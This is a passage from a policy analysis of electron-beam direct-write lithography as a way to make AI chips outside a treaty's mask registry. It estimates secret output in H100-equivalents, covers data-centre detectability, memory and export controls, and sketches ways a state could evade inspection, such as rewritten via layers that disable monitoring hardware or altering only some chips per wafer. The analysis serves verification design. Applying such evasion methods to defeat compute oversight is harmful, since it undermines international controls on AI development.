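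| Vistec, shaped-beam writers | Not given | 300 mm | None published | At least ten at compound-semiconductor foundries, plus research sites | Photonics, compound semiconductors and research |
| JEOL, JBX-8100FS | Under 10 nm | 200 mm | None published | University of Southampton; no public total | Research |
| Raith, EBPG 5200 | Under 7.8 nm | 200 mm | None published | Tongji University; no public total | Research and masks |
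| Zhejiang University, Xizhi | 8 nm | Not given | None published | One in testing in August 2025 | Quantum chips and early research |
| ZNTC, electron-beam writer | 150 nm chips | Not given | None published | Two prototypes in testing in July 2026 | Small batches, research and masks |
| LG, laser direct imaging | 1,500 nm | 600 mm panel | None published | One contract, August 2026 | Packaging |

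## Chips with only some layers written by electron beam

A fab can print most of a chip's layers through masks and write the rest directly, which engineers call mix-and-match production. The writing time is proportional to the number of layers written directly. At 85 minutes per layer, Mapper's FLX-1200 would need about 57 hours to write all 40 layers of a 28 nm chip on one wafer. Writing only two would take less than three hours, and an immersion scanner could print the other 38 in about eight minutes.

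A chip with only some layers written by electron beam poses a different problem for a mask registry than one written entirely that way. The manufacturer openly uses registered masks to make the unfinished wafers, and the log on the scanner's mask loader counts those wafers correctly. But the layers written by electron beam, which need no mask, help determine what chips the wafers become.

### IBM's gate arrays

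IBM used this method in its factories decades ago. A mainframe needed many different logic chips, so IBM made them from gate arrays, which it called masterslices. Every wafer carried the same grid of transistors and other components, and the wiring on top determined what circuit they formed. Rymaszewski, Walsh and Leehan (1981), in *Semiconductor Logic Technology in IBM*, explain that software placed and wired the logic gates for each new chip. IBM then customised the wafers with electron beams, so it didn't have to wait for masks.

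The largest masterslice chips grew from about 10 circuits in 1970 to between 1,000 and 2,000 in 1980. In the IBM 3081 mainframe, one module held about 100 masterslice chips with up to 700 circuits each, and a few modules made up the whole processor. The example shows how much variety one base design can support, although IBM may have wired some of these chips through masks.

Accounts differ on how well the machines worked. Pfeiffer (2010), in *Direct write electron beam lithography*, describes an early success in large-scale manufacturing and says the method was extremely cost-effective in IBM's quick-turnaround plants. The Chip History Center's *Historical Perspectives* (1999) says IBM promised 10 to 20 wafers an hour from its EL-3 machine but got one or two. Both accounts could be right, because a slow machine can still pay for itself if it writes only a few layers and saves weeks of waiting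 for masks.

Another early worry was that the electrons would damage transistors already on the wafer. *Application and evaluation of direct-write electron beam for ASIC's* (1988) reports no such damage in low-dose tests on chips with 24,000 logic gates.

### eASIC's single via layer

In the early 2000s several companies sold an updated version of the gate array called a structured ASIC. An ASIC is a chip designed for one job, and it normally needs a full mask set. In a structured ASIC, according to Design & Reuse's *Structured ASICs*, many customers share one prefabricated base of logic and memory, and only the top layers differ.

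Chips from the American company eASIC differed only in a single layer of vias, the small vertical connections between adjacent levels of wiring. The wires were the same in every chip, and the vias determined which of them connected.

Vias suit an electron beam because there is so little to expose. eASIC (2004) said that vias cover about 1 per cent of their layer, compared with at least 30 per cent for metal wiring, and that this made writing about ten times faster. Based on area alone, writing would be about 30 times faster, so the machine probably spent much of the remaining time moving between shapes. Only a machine that steers its beam to the pattern gains this speed, so Mapper's machine would not have benefited.

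A customer could order a small run with vias written by electron beam and switch to a mask for larger volumes, according to FPGA Journal (2005). It is unclear how many chips eASIC made with electron beams.

The vias set only the routing. The logic came from eASIC's lookup tables, small memories that store the output for each combination of inputs. These memories lose their contents without power, so the chip had to reload them each time it started. An inspector with every mask and the via pattern still couldn't have worked out what circuit the chip would form.

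### Prototypes at Fujitsu and Crolles

Other companies wrote the finest layers by electron beam because masks for those layers cost the most. In October 2007 e-Shuttle, a joint venture of Fujitsu and the equipment maker Advantest, began offering 65 nm prototypes. *E-shuttle starts 65nm prototyping with e-beam direct write* (Doe, 2007) reports that the company planned to write some of the narrow lower wiring layers first and add transistor layers about six months later. The company would keep using masks for the wide upper layers, where they were relatively cheap.

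Each customer received 30 chips. Fujitsu already cut the price of prototypes by at least 20 per cent by putting several customers' designs on one wafer, and it expected direct writing to save another 10 to 20 per cent. In *Electron Beam Direct Writing technology for LSI prototyping business*, Tsuchikawa, Hoshino and colleagues (2010) reported that they were using direct writing commercially for 65 nm chips, mainly on critical wiring layers, with a yield good enough for production.

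An alliance of chipmakers at Crolles, near Grenoble, used two of Vistec's shaped-beam writers to print the critical layers of future chip generations before scanners could. *Electron beam direct write lithography flexibility for ASIC manufacturing* (Pain, Jurdit and colleagues, 2005) describes a 45 nm version of SRAM, the fast memory built into processors.

*Direct write lithography* (Pain, Tedesco and Constancias, 2006) reports an average of only one wafer a day for a product with a half-pitch of 90 nm. The overlay error between the transistor gates and the contacts above them was 36 nm, which was acceptable for that product but barely acceptable for the next generation, at 65 nm.

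The Crolles engineers also found that some layers are easier to align than others. The writer scans its beam across marks left by earlier layers and detects the electrons that bounce back. Copper and tungsten marks stand out, so wiring layers are easy to align. The lowest transistor layers are the hardest, because the materials in their marks give almost the same signal. The scan also exposes the resist over each mark, so the machine can use a mark only once.

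Pain, Tedesco and Constancias estimated what mixed production could save a large fab. In their example, the fab writes the ten most critical layers of a 45 nm half-pitch chip on a tenth of its wafers and uses masks for the rest. It avoids 60 per cent of the mask costs, and its total lithography costs fall by up to 66 per cent for small runs. But they assumed a machine that writes 20 wafers an hour, at least ten times the typical rate of one chamber of Multibeam's MBX.

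### The code that Leti and Mapper wrote

In 2018 CEA-Leti and Mapper presented work on making each chip on a wafer different, which a mask can't do. They planned to add one maskless via layer to a standard 40 nm process. The pattern of vias and gaps between two levels of wiring would give each chip its own code. eeNews Europe's *Dutch collaboration aims to bring secure ICs and support to market* identifies the 40 nm process as STMicroelectronics'.

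*Process development of a maskless N40 via level for security application*, by Isabelle Servin of Leti and colleagues, describes four steps. The engineers first used a single-beam machine at 50 kV to write vias on test wafers with layers like those of the 40 nm process, and etched partway into the insulator. They then wrote and etched vias on product wafers with the same machine. Next they switched to the FLX-1200, which works at 5 kV, and showed that they could etch the vias it wrote. Finally, they used the FLX-1200 to expose the via pattern on a product wafer, but they had not yet etched it.

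The demonstration therefore did not produce a finished chip with a working code. The public announcement, Embedded Computing Design's *Leti and Mapper develop individualized chips with maskless lithography in CMOS process* (2018), nevertheless calls the work a breakthrough that "encrypts individual chips with a code". The paper says only that the process was ready for the first demonstrations to customers. CEA's *Cybersecurity* (2018) adds that engineers could adapt the process to 28 nm chips.

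The announcement also said that the FLX-1200's speed was "compatible with optical systems". This is hard to reconcile with Mapper's tests, in which the machine wrote about one wafer an hour, though that rate may be fast enough for a single layer.

Mapper and the security company Irdeto had set up a joint venture, UniqIC, to sell the idea. UniqIC projected a cost of less than 1 cent per chip at high volume. A $10 million machine that wrote one wafer an hour for five years would add about $230 per wafer, before labour and maintenance. With 5,000 chips on the wafer, that is nearly 5 cents per chip. UniqIC would have needed a faster machine or chips of about 3 mm² to reach 1 cent.

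UniqIC planned to make its first security chip with Mapper's machine in the second half of 2018, but Mapper went bankrupt that December. A successor, Sandgrain, started in 2019. It writes identities by breaking chosen contacts in a read-only memory, according to Bits&Chips' *Dutch industry veterans bag €1.3M to raise device security and circularity*. It launched a chip in 2026 on a much older 180 nm process at the foundry X-Fab, according to Bits&Chips' *Sandgrain launches security chip in X-Fab process*. It is unclear whether Sandgrain still uses an electron beam.

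### How much unregistered layers can change

A fab that used IBM's or eASIC's approach could make many different chips from the same base layers, and the registry would show the same masks for each chip.

Reviewers should notice if the filed design lacks a layer, because the wiring above and below it would not connect. A more careful government would file a complete mask set, leave one mask unused and write a different version of that layer with an electron beam. The loader's log would then be missing one exposure per wafer.

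Hybrid lithography might hide even that. Pain, Tedesco and Constancias describe exposing one coat of resist to light for the large shapes and to electrons for the fine ones, then developing it once. A fab could print a registered via mask normally and write a few extra vias with the beam before developing the wafer. The log would contain every expected exposure. If the resist washes away where it is exposed, the beam could add connections but not remove them. This use is speculative, but laboratories have already tried every process step it needs.

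However, the upper layers can't add transistors. A processor's multipliers, memory and external connections all depend on transistors in the lowest layers, and the first few levels of wiring join those transistors into working units. If reviewers find no large arrays of multipliers in those layers, writing a few layers above them by electron beam won't add any. For example, a government couldn't turn an ordinary phone chip into a powerful AI processor by moving some vias.

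Chipmakers often include spare units in case some are faulty, and later disable the ones they don't need with fuses or software. A government might register a processor with far more spare multipliers than it needed, leave them unconnected in the filed design, and then connect them with vias written by electron beam. But enough hidden multipliers to matter would fill a large part of the chip, and reviewers would probably ask why they were there. If the reviewers accepted them, the government could also switch them on with fuses or software, which is much easier than electron-beam writing. The advantage of the electron beam is that the filed layout would show no way to switch them on.

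Small changes could do more harm to a treaty that depends on features inside the chip. A rewritten via layer could disconnect the monitoring hardware that Scher and Thiergart want inspectors to check for, or feed it a constant signal, while every transistor still matched the filed design. If a treaty allowed only chips with slow links to other chips, wiring written by electron beam might restore faster links if the base already contained the necessary circuits. This could make permitted chips much more useful for training large models.

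A fab could also use the beam to alter only some of the chips on a wafer and leave the others as filed with the registry. If it altered one chip in ten, inspectors who opened ten at random would have about a 35 per cent chance of finding nothing wrong. They would also have to compare the upper wiring, because checking only the transistors would not reveal the change.

Machines on sale in 2026 make this kind of evasion possible. Multibeam's MBX can't write the finest layers of a 28 nm chip, but the upper wiring of even an advanced processor is much coarser. Metal marks also make those layers easier to align. Mixed production is therefore more practical than writing a whole AI processor by electron beam, though it gives a government less freedom to change the design.

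Generic bases are harder to judge. A wafer of gate arrays or lookup tables could become an AI processor or a network switch, so reviewing the base reveals little about what the finished chip will do. FPGA Journal said eASIC's chips came close to conventional custom chips in density, performance and power consumption. But a flexible base uses silicon area for options that a given design doesn't need, so an AI processor made this way would probably require more wafers for the same computing power.

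A treaty body could assess each generic base as if it were the most powerful chip it could become. It would need a rule like this even if nobody used electron beams, because customers already buy field-programmable gate arrays, chips whose circuits they configure with a data file. The rule would burden lawful makers of flexible chips but would not affect most fixed designs.

The electron-beam writing can happen at a different site from the fab that made the base. UniqIC expected a fab to send partly finished wafers to an electron-beam site and take them back for completion. Wafers already move between sites in a similar way for other reasons. For example, the prototyping service Europractice offers 130 nm wafers that STMicroelectronics makes with four levels of copper wiring, and to which CEA-Leti adds layers of a new type of memory. Shavit's chain of custody would have to track unfinished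 wafers between sites and record what the second site did to them.

### Using written codes to trace chips

Making every chip different could also help inspectors. Shavit's proposed directory of AI chips needs a reliable way to tell chips apart. Manufacturers already program an electronic identity into the memory of many digital chips during testing, recording the production lot, the wafer and the chip's position on it. Semiconductor Engineering's *Untrusted Analog Components Add Risks For Critical Infrastructure* reports that these identities are no longer good enough for security or for a trusted supply chain.

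A code written in vias is part of the chip's structure, so software can't change it. UniqIC said its key would be spread across tens of thousands of vias and would be almost impossible to find, even for someone who stripped several chips layer by layer. UniqIC also said that finding one chip's key would reveal nothing about the others. These are a seller's claims about a product that had not yet been made, but they describe the properties inspectors would want.

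Cost would hardly matter for AI processors. A wafer holds perhaps 60 to 80 large processors, so the $230 per wafer estimated for Mapper's machine comes to about $3 or $4 per processor. Speed need not be an obstacle either, since Multibeam's MBX can write simple identity codes on up to 25 wafers an hour.

The treaty body could issue the codes before production and check them in data centres. A chip with no valid code would be suspect whether its maker had used secret masks or written every layer directly. But inspectors would need access to the data centre and a way to authenticate each chip. If a chip simply output its code, anyone who read the code could easily copy it.

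The operator of the electron-beam writer is another weak point, because they could put the same code on two chips instead of giving each chip its own. Inspectors would have to control the list of codes and watch the machine that writes them.

Physically unclonable functions, or PUFs, avoid this problem by using tiny random differences between chips as fingerprints. Nobody chooses the fingerprint, so the fab can't deliberately repeat it, but someone normally has to measure each chip and keep a record. MIT News' *Chip processing method could assist cryptography schemes keep data secure* describes a way to avoid keeping that record. Researchers created shared randomness at the edge between two neighbouring chips before cutting them apart, so that one could later authenticate the other. In principle, inspectors could keep one chip from each pair.

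Written codes would also complicate the inspection of chip designs. If tens of thousands of vias may lawfully differ from chip to chip, a forbidden connection could be hidden among them. A treaty could confine the code to one small block and require everything else to match the filed design. eeNews Europe's *E-beam litho enables secure chip partnership* describes a version that would meet this requirement, with the code in a small core inside a larger chip. But a thief would then know where to look for the code, and UniqIC wanted to prevent that by spreading the code out.

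## How many AI chips could be made without registered masks

A direct-write machine that took an hour per layer could make about 5,000 large 28 nm chips a year, if it could align the layers accurately enough. Together, those chips might have the computing power of about 500 H100s, the Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit of AI computing. Nvidia will ship that much computing power about every 12 minutes in 2026. But one proposed treaty would require monitoring of any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, and one machine could make enough chips to exceed that limit in under two weeks.

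### One machine's output in a year

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of this kind. The one below is new, and several of its inputs are assumptions that a reader may want to change. It starts with the number of wafers that one machine finishes in a year of work, or one tool-year:

wafers per tool-year = working hours ÷ (written layers × hours per layer)

The base case assumes that the machine works 7,000 hours a year, or 80 per cent of the time, and takes an hour to write each layer of a wafer. It also assumes 40 written layers per wafer, the upper end of the mask count for a 28 nm chip. An hour per layer is slightly faster than Mapper's FLX-1200 managed in 2017 and matches the slower speed that Multibeam gives for its MBX. At this rate, the machine finishes 175 wafers a year.

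The base case assumes a realistic speed, but somebody would still have to develop the machine, because neither the FLX-1200 nor the MBX is accurate enough. The FLX-1200's overlay error was about three times too large for a 28 nm chip's critical layers, and the MBX's densest lines are slightly too coarse.

The research group Epoch AI puts the maximum size of a single logic die, the piece of silicon that does the computing, at about 850 mm². About 60 whole dies of that size fit on a 300 mm wafer.

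Some of them will have fatal defects. If defects land at random, the fraction of dies without any is

yield = e^(−D × A)

where D is the number of fatal defects per square centimetre and A is the area of the die. For half of its 850 mm² dies to work, a fab would need a D of about 0.08. At 0.2, only 18 per cent would work. Large dies are difficult even for experienced fabs. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) reports that SMIC makes phone processors successfully on its newest process but would probably get low yields on much larger AI chips.

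A 28 nm process is more mature than that one, and designers can add spare circuits so that a chip with a defect still works. The base case assumes a 50 per cent yield, or 30 working chips per wafer, which gives 5,250 chips per tool-year. A new kind of writing machine could easily do worse, especially at first.

### How much slower a 28 nm chip is

A chip's share of an H100 depends on how many operations it performs per second and how many bits each operation handles. In MIRI's draft treaty, Scher and colleagues multiply the two, counting operations in trillions, and call the product total processing performance. An H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its total processing performance is 15,824.

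Google's first AI chip, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), was also made at 28 nm. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) gives its peak speed as 92 trillion 8-bit operations a second. Its total processing performance is therefore 736, or about 5 per cent of an H100's. The TPU had less than half the area of a 662 mm² Intel processor, so a die of 850 mm² could hold at least two and a half times as many of the same circuits and would have about 12 per cent of an H100's performance. The base case rounds this down to a tenth, so 5,250 chips equal 525 H100s.

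A tenth is probably near the top of the range, because the TPU could only run AI models that Google had already trained. It worked with 8-bit whole numbers, while training normally uses floating-point numbers, which need larger circuits. Jouppi and colleagues compared the TPU with Nvidia's K80, a 28 nm graphics processor that uses floating-point numbers. Each K80 die performed 2.8 trillion 32-bit operations a second, giving it 0.6 per cent of an H100's total processing performance. A modern designer could do much better than the K80, which had no special circuits for multiplying matrices. But if the secret chips only matched the K80, a year's output would equal about 30 H100s rather than 525.

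Peak speed also overstates what an old chip achieves in practice. Jouppi and colleagues found that the TPU's arithmetic circuits often waited for data from its slow memory. They estimated that the faster memory used on graphics cards would have tripled the TPU's actual speed.

### Faster and slower machines

The table below shows how the result changes with the machine and the number of layers it writes. Every row assumes 7,000 hours and 30 working chips per wafer. A 28 nm chip counts as a tenth of an H100, and a 5 nm chip counts as one.

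| Case | Written layers | Time per layer | Wafers per tool-year | Working chips | H100-equivalents | Tool-years to reach 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Converted mask writer, 28 nm | 40 | 20 hours | 9 | 260 | 26 | 380 |
| Converted mask writer with finer beams, 5 nm | 70 | 80 hours | 1 | 38 | 38 | 270 |
| Mapper's FLX-1200 in 2017 | 40 | 85 minutes | 124 | 3,700 | 370 | 27 |
| Base case | 40 | 1 hour | 175 | 5,250 | 525 | 19 |
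| One MBX chamber at its faster speed | 40 | 30 minutes | 350 | 10,500 | 1,050 | 10 |
| Mapper's planned machine | 40 | 6 minutes | 1,750 | 52,500 | 5,250 | 2 |
| Mixed production | 4 | 1 hour | 1,750 | 52,500 | up to 5,250 | 2 |

With a converted mask writer, a government would get slightly more computing power from a few 5 nm chips than from several times as many 28 nm ones, because a 5 nm chip takes about seven times as long to write but has ten times the computing power. However, making 5 nm chips would also require an overlay error of less than 3 nm and a fab that can carry out the rest of a 5 nm process, which very few fabs can do. A government with such a fab probably has scanners too, and would do far better using them with secret masks.

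In the mixed case, the fab prints 36 layers through masks and writes only four directly, so one machine can finish ten times as many wafers. But those 36 layers require registered masks, and they include the lowest layers, which contain the multipliers. The machine could alter 52,500 chips a year, but it could not add that much computing power without the registry's knowledge, so the figure of 5,250 H100-equivalents is an upper limit.

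The machines themselves might be affordable. At Mapper's reported price of $10 million each, the 19 in the base case would cost $190 million and produce 10,000 H100-equivalents in a year. Scher and colleagues put the 2025 price of 16 H100s at about $500,000, so 10,000 would have cost about $310 million. This leaves out the fab, the wafers and the work of making Mapper's design accurate enough, which would probably cost more than the machines. A government that can't buy chips openly might still be willing to pay the full cost.

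A government would have more trouble finding 19 machines, because so few exist. Even if it found them, the method would be very slow. One hidden immersion scanner could print in little more than a day as many 28 nm wafers as the base-case machine writes in a year.

### Compared with the world's AI chips

Epoch AI estimates that chipmakers had sold AI chips equal to about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, and that about 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation. In the base case, one direct-write machine running for a year would add 0.003 per cent to the computing power in operation. Epoch AI also estimates that Nvidia will produce 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and Huawei 880,000, a rate at which Huawei would match the machine's yearly output in about five hours.

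Smugglers have already moved far more computing power into China than direct writing could plausibly supply. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts the amount smuggled through 2025 at between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents, with a median estimate of 660,000. Making 660,000 H100-equivalents by direct writing would take more than 1,200 tool-years.

A government could also hide chips that it already owns when a treaty takes effect. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that inspectors could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips. If they missed 1.5 per cent of the 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025, 240,000 would stay hidden. It would take 19 base-case machines 24 years to make that many.

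Direct writing therefore makes little sense in a treaty's first years for a government that can smuggle or hide chips, but it could become more useful later. Scher and colleagues note that AI chips typically last only a few years, while their draft treaty might have to last for decades. A hidden stock would shrink as chips failed, and smuggling would become harder if inspectors tracked every new chip, but a secret production line could keep replacing the failed chips.

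### Limits in proposed treaties

Proposed treaties differ greatly in how much computing power they would allow without monitoring. MIRI's draft sets the lowest limit. It would require inspectors to monitor any cluster with more computing power or more memory than 16 H100s, which have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total. Clusters of old chips could reach the memory limit first. If each 28 nm chip had 16 gigabytes, 80 of them would reach it with only half the permitted computing power.

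*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) collects the limits from several other proposals. *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, would license clusters above 10¹⁷ operations per second (about 100 H100s) and ban those above 10¹⁹ (about 10,000 H100s). Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* sets both limits ten times higher, at about 1,000 and 100,000 H100s. These counts use an H100's 16-bit speed of about 10¹⁵ operations per second.

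| Limit | H100-equivalents | Working time for the base-case machine | Working time for a converted mask writer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft treaty, monitoring | 16 | 11 days | 7 months |
| *A Narrow Path*, licence | 100 | 10 weeks | 4 years |
| *Keep the Future Human*, licence | 1,000 | 2 years | 38 years |
| *A Narrow Path*, ban | 10,000 | 19 years | 380 years |
| *Keep the Future Human*, ban | 100,000 | 190 years | 3,800 years |

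Under MIRI's draft, even one slow machine could be a serious problem. The draft also bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need two years to reach that total, assuming 8-bit arithmetic and chips that are busy half the time. The 525 H100-equivalents that one machine could make in a year would need about three weeks at the same efficiency.

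That result again depends on the performance ratio. If the secret chips performed only as well as the K80, 5,250 of them would take more than four years to perform 10²⁴ operations. A treaty body assessing the risk from direct writing should find out how well a modern 28 nm chip could train AI models, because this affects the result more than any plausible error in the number of layers or working hours.

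The draft's definitions might also miss AI chips made with older processes. The draft treats AI chips as a subset of "advanced computer chips", which it defines as those made at 28 nm or better. Read literally, this definition excludes a 40 nm AI processor, although according to the commentary the treaty should cover any large cluster that can train or run AI. A 40 nm chip would have less computing power than a 28 nm one, but its coarser patterns would be easier to write with an electron beam.

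### Power and what satellites could see

A government would also have to hide the data centre where it used the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably find data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts (MW), enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones, whose cooling equipment is less distinctive. A 10 MW data centre fits into about 2,000 m² but needs large cooling towers, which only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings smaller than 18,500 m² have. A 1 MW data centre can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or hotel, and a 0.1 MW data centre fits entirely inside a 12-metre container.

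The figure of 10 MW comes from a single study by Joshua Clymer, who built a program to recognise data centres in satellite images. The program found every data centre above 10 MW in the sample and missed all four smaller ones, which drew between 0.5 and 3.2 MW. Four cases are too few to set a firm limit. Koopmanschap and Barten also caution that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites, and that a government might hide 10,000 H100s or more by disguising its data centre. Scher and colleagues think sites with 10,000 chips are probably fairly easy to find, but those with 1,000 may not be.

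Old chips make a data centre easier to find because they use more power for the same work. Nvidia rates the H100 at 700 watts. The TPU's rating was 75 watts, but it would take more than 21 TPUs to match an H100's total processing performance, and together they would draw about 1,600 watts. K80s would draw 38 times the H100's power for the same performance.

A data centre with the computing power of 10,000 H100s would draw about 23 MW if its chips were as efficient as the TPU. At an illustrative 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, its electricity would cost about $20 million a year, compared with $9 million for the same site using H100s. A government that had paid for a secret fab could afford the difference. The greater risk is that inspectors notice the site, because it would reach 10 MW with only about 4,300 H100-equivalents, or about 260 if its chips were as inefficient as the K80.

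The 5,250 chips from one tool-year would draw only about 1.2 MW at the TPU's efficiency, which is in the range that Clymer's program missed. A government with more chips could divide them among several buildings. Scher and Thiergart warn that better distributed training methods could let several sites of, say, 5,000 chips each do a large training run together, so they prefer tracking chips from the factory onwards to searching for secret data centres. But tracking works only if inspectors know about the chips when they leave the fab, and direct writing may prevent that.

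### Memory and packaging

Most advanced AI processors also need stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Koopmanschap and Barten note that only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce HBM in quantity, and that TSMC dominates the packaging that joins it to the processor. MIRI's draft would require monitoring of HBM production as well as the fabs that make logic chips. Monitoring HBM could help inspectors detect secretly made processors even if they had missed the lithography machine used to make them.

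Epoch AI finds that a shortage of HBM limits Huawei's production in 2026 more than anything else does. If Huawei used only Chinese-made HBM, its output could stay at about 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. Epoch expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, half of them a version called the Ascend 950PR. This version probably uses memory similar to the ordinary kind in phones, and it has half the memory bandwidth of Huawei's previous chip.

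But a 28 nm chip needs much less bandwidth because it computes more slowly. An H100's memory supplies 3.35 terabytes a second. A chip with a tenth of its speed would need about 0.34 terabytes a second to keep the same ratio of bandwidth to computing speed, or about a fifth of what the 950PR achieves without HBM. A government could therefore mount ordinary memory next to the chip on a circuit board and avoid both HBM and advanced packaging. With 8 gigabytes per chip, a year's output would need 42 terabytes of memory, about as much as a few thousand ordinary computers contain. Inspectors would be unlikely to notice a purchase that small.

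A secret 5 nm processor would need HBM, but one machine could write only a few dozen of these processors in a year. If each had 80 gigabytes, as an H100 does, 38 processors would need about 3 terabytes. Smugglers already handle much more than that, and Epoch expects Huawei to make about 80,000 chips with smuggled HBM in 2026. Limited HBM supply would therefore do little to prevent someone from making a few dozen chips in secret, though it would strongly constrain making hundreds of thousands.

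Slow chips are also harder to build into a cluster because more of them have to be connected. Matching 10,000 H100s would take 100,000 of the 28 nm chips. During training, the chips constantly exchange results, and Epoch notes that they spend more time waiting for data as the cluster grows. Huawei has shown that good networking can partly compensate for weak chips. Its CloudMatrix system joins 384 processors across 16 racks into one fast network, while Nvidia's comparable system joins 72. But Huawei's latest processor is about half as fast as an H100, and connecting chips that are a tenth as fast or slower would be much harder.

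### When less computing power is enough

The danger from a few thousand H100-equivalents depends on what people can do with them, which changes over time. Koopmanschap and Barten examine which parts of a treaty would fail first as the computing power needed for a violation falls. A treaty body would have to stop misuse of the chips it monitors, keep new chips from escaping monitoring, and find the chips that governments have hidden. They argue that inspectors could handle the first two tasks even at low limits by tracking each chip individually. Finding hidden chips gets much harder at low limits, because a small data centre looks like any other building.

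Koopmanschap and Barten are optimistic about new chips, except when it comes to controls on fabs. They think that nobody can build a secret fab for the most advanced AI chips today, because it would be too large and complex. Supply is tight even for companies that operate openly, and CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026) says that new chipmaking capacity takes years to build. But if fewer, weaker chips were enough to violate the treaty, a smaller and simpler fab could make them, and a government might be able to hide it.

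Koopmanschap and Barten nevertheless expect the search for hidden data centres to fail before the search for secret fabs, because they think a secret fab would still be larger and easier to detect than the data centre that used its chips. They recommend tracking chipmaking equipment as well as chips, which would strengthen fab controls as the limit falls.

Direct writing makes that ranking less certain. A government might not need a separate secret fab, because it could send wafers from a declared one to a hidden writing machine and bring them back for etching. Inspectors would then have to find a few hundred extra wafers a year in the declared fab rather than a secret fab. But a wafer written entirely by electron beam would have to make that trip about 40 times, which gives inspectors who count wafers many chances to notice it. The government could avoid those trips only by hiding all the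 other machines too, and then Koopmanschap and Barten's argument would apply again.

Even a small amount of secret chip production would also make the search for data centres harder to finish. Koopmanschap and Barten say that if no new chips can escape monitoring, inspectors need to search for hidden ones only when a country joins the treaty. If a secret machine kept adding a few hundred H100-equivalents a year, inspectors would have to keep searching for as long as the treaty lasted.

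The computing power needed for a dangerous project could fall quickly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computation needed to train a model of given ability to a third each year. At that rate, a project that needed 10,000 H100-equivalents when a treaty began would need about 3,300 after one year, 1,100 after two and 370 after three. The base-case machine would take 19 years to make 10,000 H100-equivalents but less than nine months to make 370.

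MIRI's draft would restrict research into more efficient training partly to prevent this. If the restrictions worked, a few direct-write machines would remain a minor source of computing power under any treaty with a limit of 10,000 H100s. If they failed, the treaty body would have to lower its limit every year, and each reduction would make slow machines and old chips more useful to a government that wanted to cheat.

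## Export controls and inspection methods for direct-write tools

Most machines that could write a useful chip without masks already need an export licence, so a treaty body could begin with the licensing records. Those records show who bought a machine but not what it writes, so inspectors would also have to watch the machine, count wafers in the fab or open up finished chips. They could do all of this in a declared fab, although some methods would miss the small quantities that direct writing produces.

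### The export-control entries

Governments coordinate controls on chipmaking equipment mainly through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of more than 40 countries that agree on a common list of goods with both civilian and military uses. Each member writes the list into its own law. Its members include Russia but not China.

The American version is in *The Commerce Control List*, published in the eCFR, the government's online collection of federal regulations. As of August 2026, entry 3B001.f.4 covers equipment designed to make chips by direct writing with a deflected, focused electron beam, if the beam can narrow to 15 nm or less or the overlay error (mean plus three standard deviations) is below 27 nm.

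Entry 3B001.f.3 covers mask writers that use an electron, ion or laser beam. A mask writer needs a licence if its spot is narrower than 65 nm and it places patterns to within 17 nm, or if it can align a second layer on the mask to within 23 nm.

The European Commission's *EU list of dual use items (Annex 1)* (2025) has the same thresholds. The EU replaced that list on 20 November 2026, partly to adopt changes that Wassenaar members had agreed in 2025, according to The Brussels Times article *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026). *Check your material master* (2026), a summary by the trade-software company AEB, lists additions for metal deposition, EUV lithography, EUV masks and wafer cleaning but none for direct writing, so the old thresholds probably still apply.

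Governments have tightened export controls on scanners more than on direct-write machines. The original EU entry for scanners covers those with a finest feature of 45 nm or less, estimated as 0.35 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture. This formula gives 50 nm for an immersion scanner, so the entry doesn't cover it. A newer entry lowers the factor to 0.25, which gives 36 nm, and covers the scanner if its overlay error is also 1.5 nm or less. The 2025 list has no similar additional entry for direct-write machines.

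US export law is similarly stricter on scanners and EUV masks than on direct-write machines. Scanners are subject to special rules for China and other countries under a US arms embargo, and EUV masks are subject to a "worldwide control". Direct-write machines are subject only to an ordinary national-security control, which exempts many allies. An exporter may therefore need a licence to send an EUV mask to a country but not to send a maskless machine there.

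### Which machines the entries cover

The table compares published figures for direct-write machines with the thresholds in 3B001.f.4.

| Machine | Published figures | Within the thresholds? |
|---|---|---|
| Mapper, FLX-1200 | Overlay 25 nm, or 15 nm after calibration | Yes |
| SecureFoundry, Hyper-Beam Array | No overlay or beam size | Probably, if it performs like Mapper's machine |
| Multibeam, MBX | Overlay about 15 nm for 50 nm lines | Yes |
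| JEOL, JBX-8100FS | Lines under 10 nm | Yes |
| Raith, EBPG 5200 | Lines under 7.8 nm | Yes |
| Zhejiang University, Xizhi | Lines 8 nm wide | Yes, but China is outside Wassenaar |
| ZNTC, electron-beam writer | 150 nm chips, no overlay | Probably not |
| Converted IMS mask writer | Beams 20 nm wide, overlay untested | Only if its overlay error is below 27 nm |
| LG, laser direct imaging | Lines 1,500 nm wide | No, because it uses light |

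The latest mask writers easily meet the thresholds in 3B001.f.3 even before conversion. NuFlare's MBM-2000PLUS, for example, places patterns to within 1.3 nm. A government that imported one to convert it would therefore need a licence at the start.

The overlay threshold is loose enough for a treaty's purposes. The critical layers of a 28 nm chip can tolerate an overlay error of only about 8 nm, so any machine accurate enough to write a whole AI processor falls well within the limit. A machine just outside the limit could still write coarse upper wiring, with a half-pitch of roughly 150 nm or more, if it aligned that wiring with the same accuracy relative to feature size. That might be enough to alter a permitted chip in mixed production.

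The American list also covers electron-beam resists, but only those that need a dose of 1 µC/cm² or less. The fastest resist that Yang and colleagues mention needs twice that, and fine patterns need about 100 times as much. The control would not stop a government from buying the resist for secret chips.

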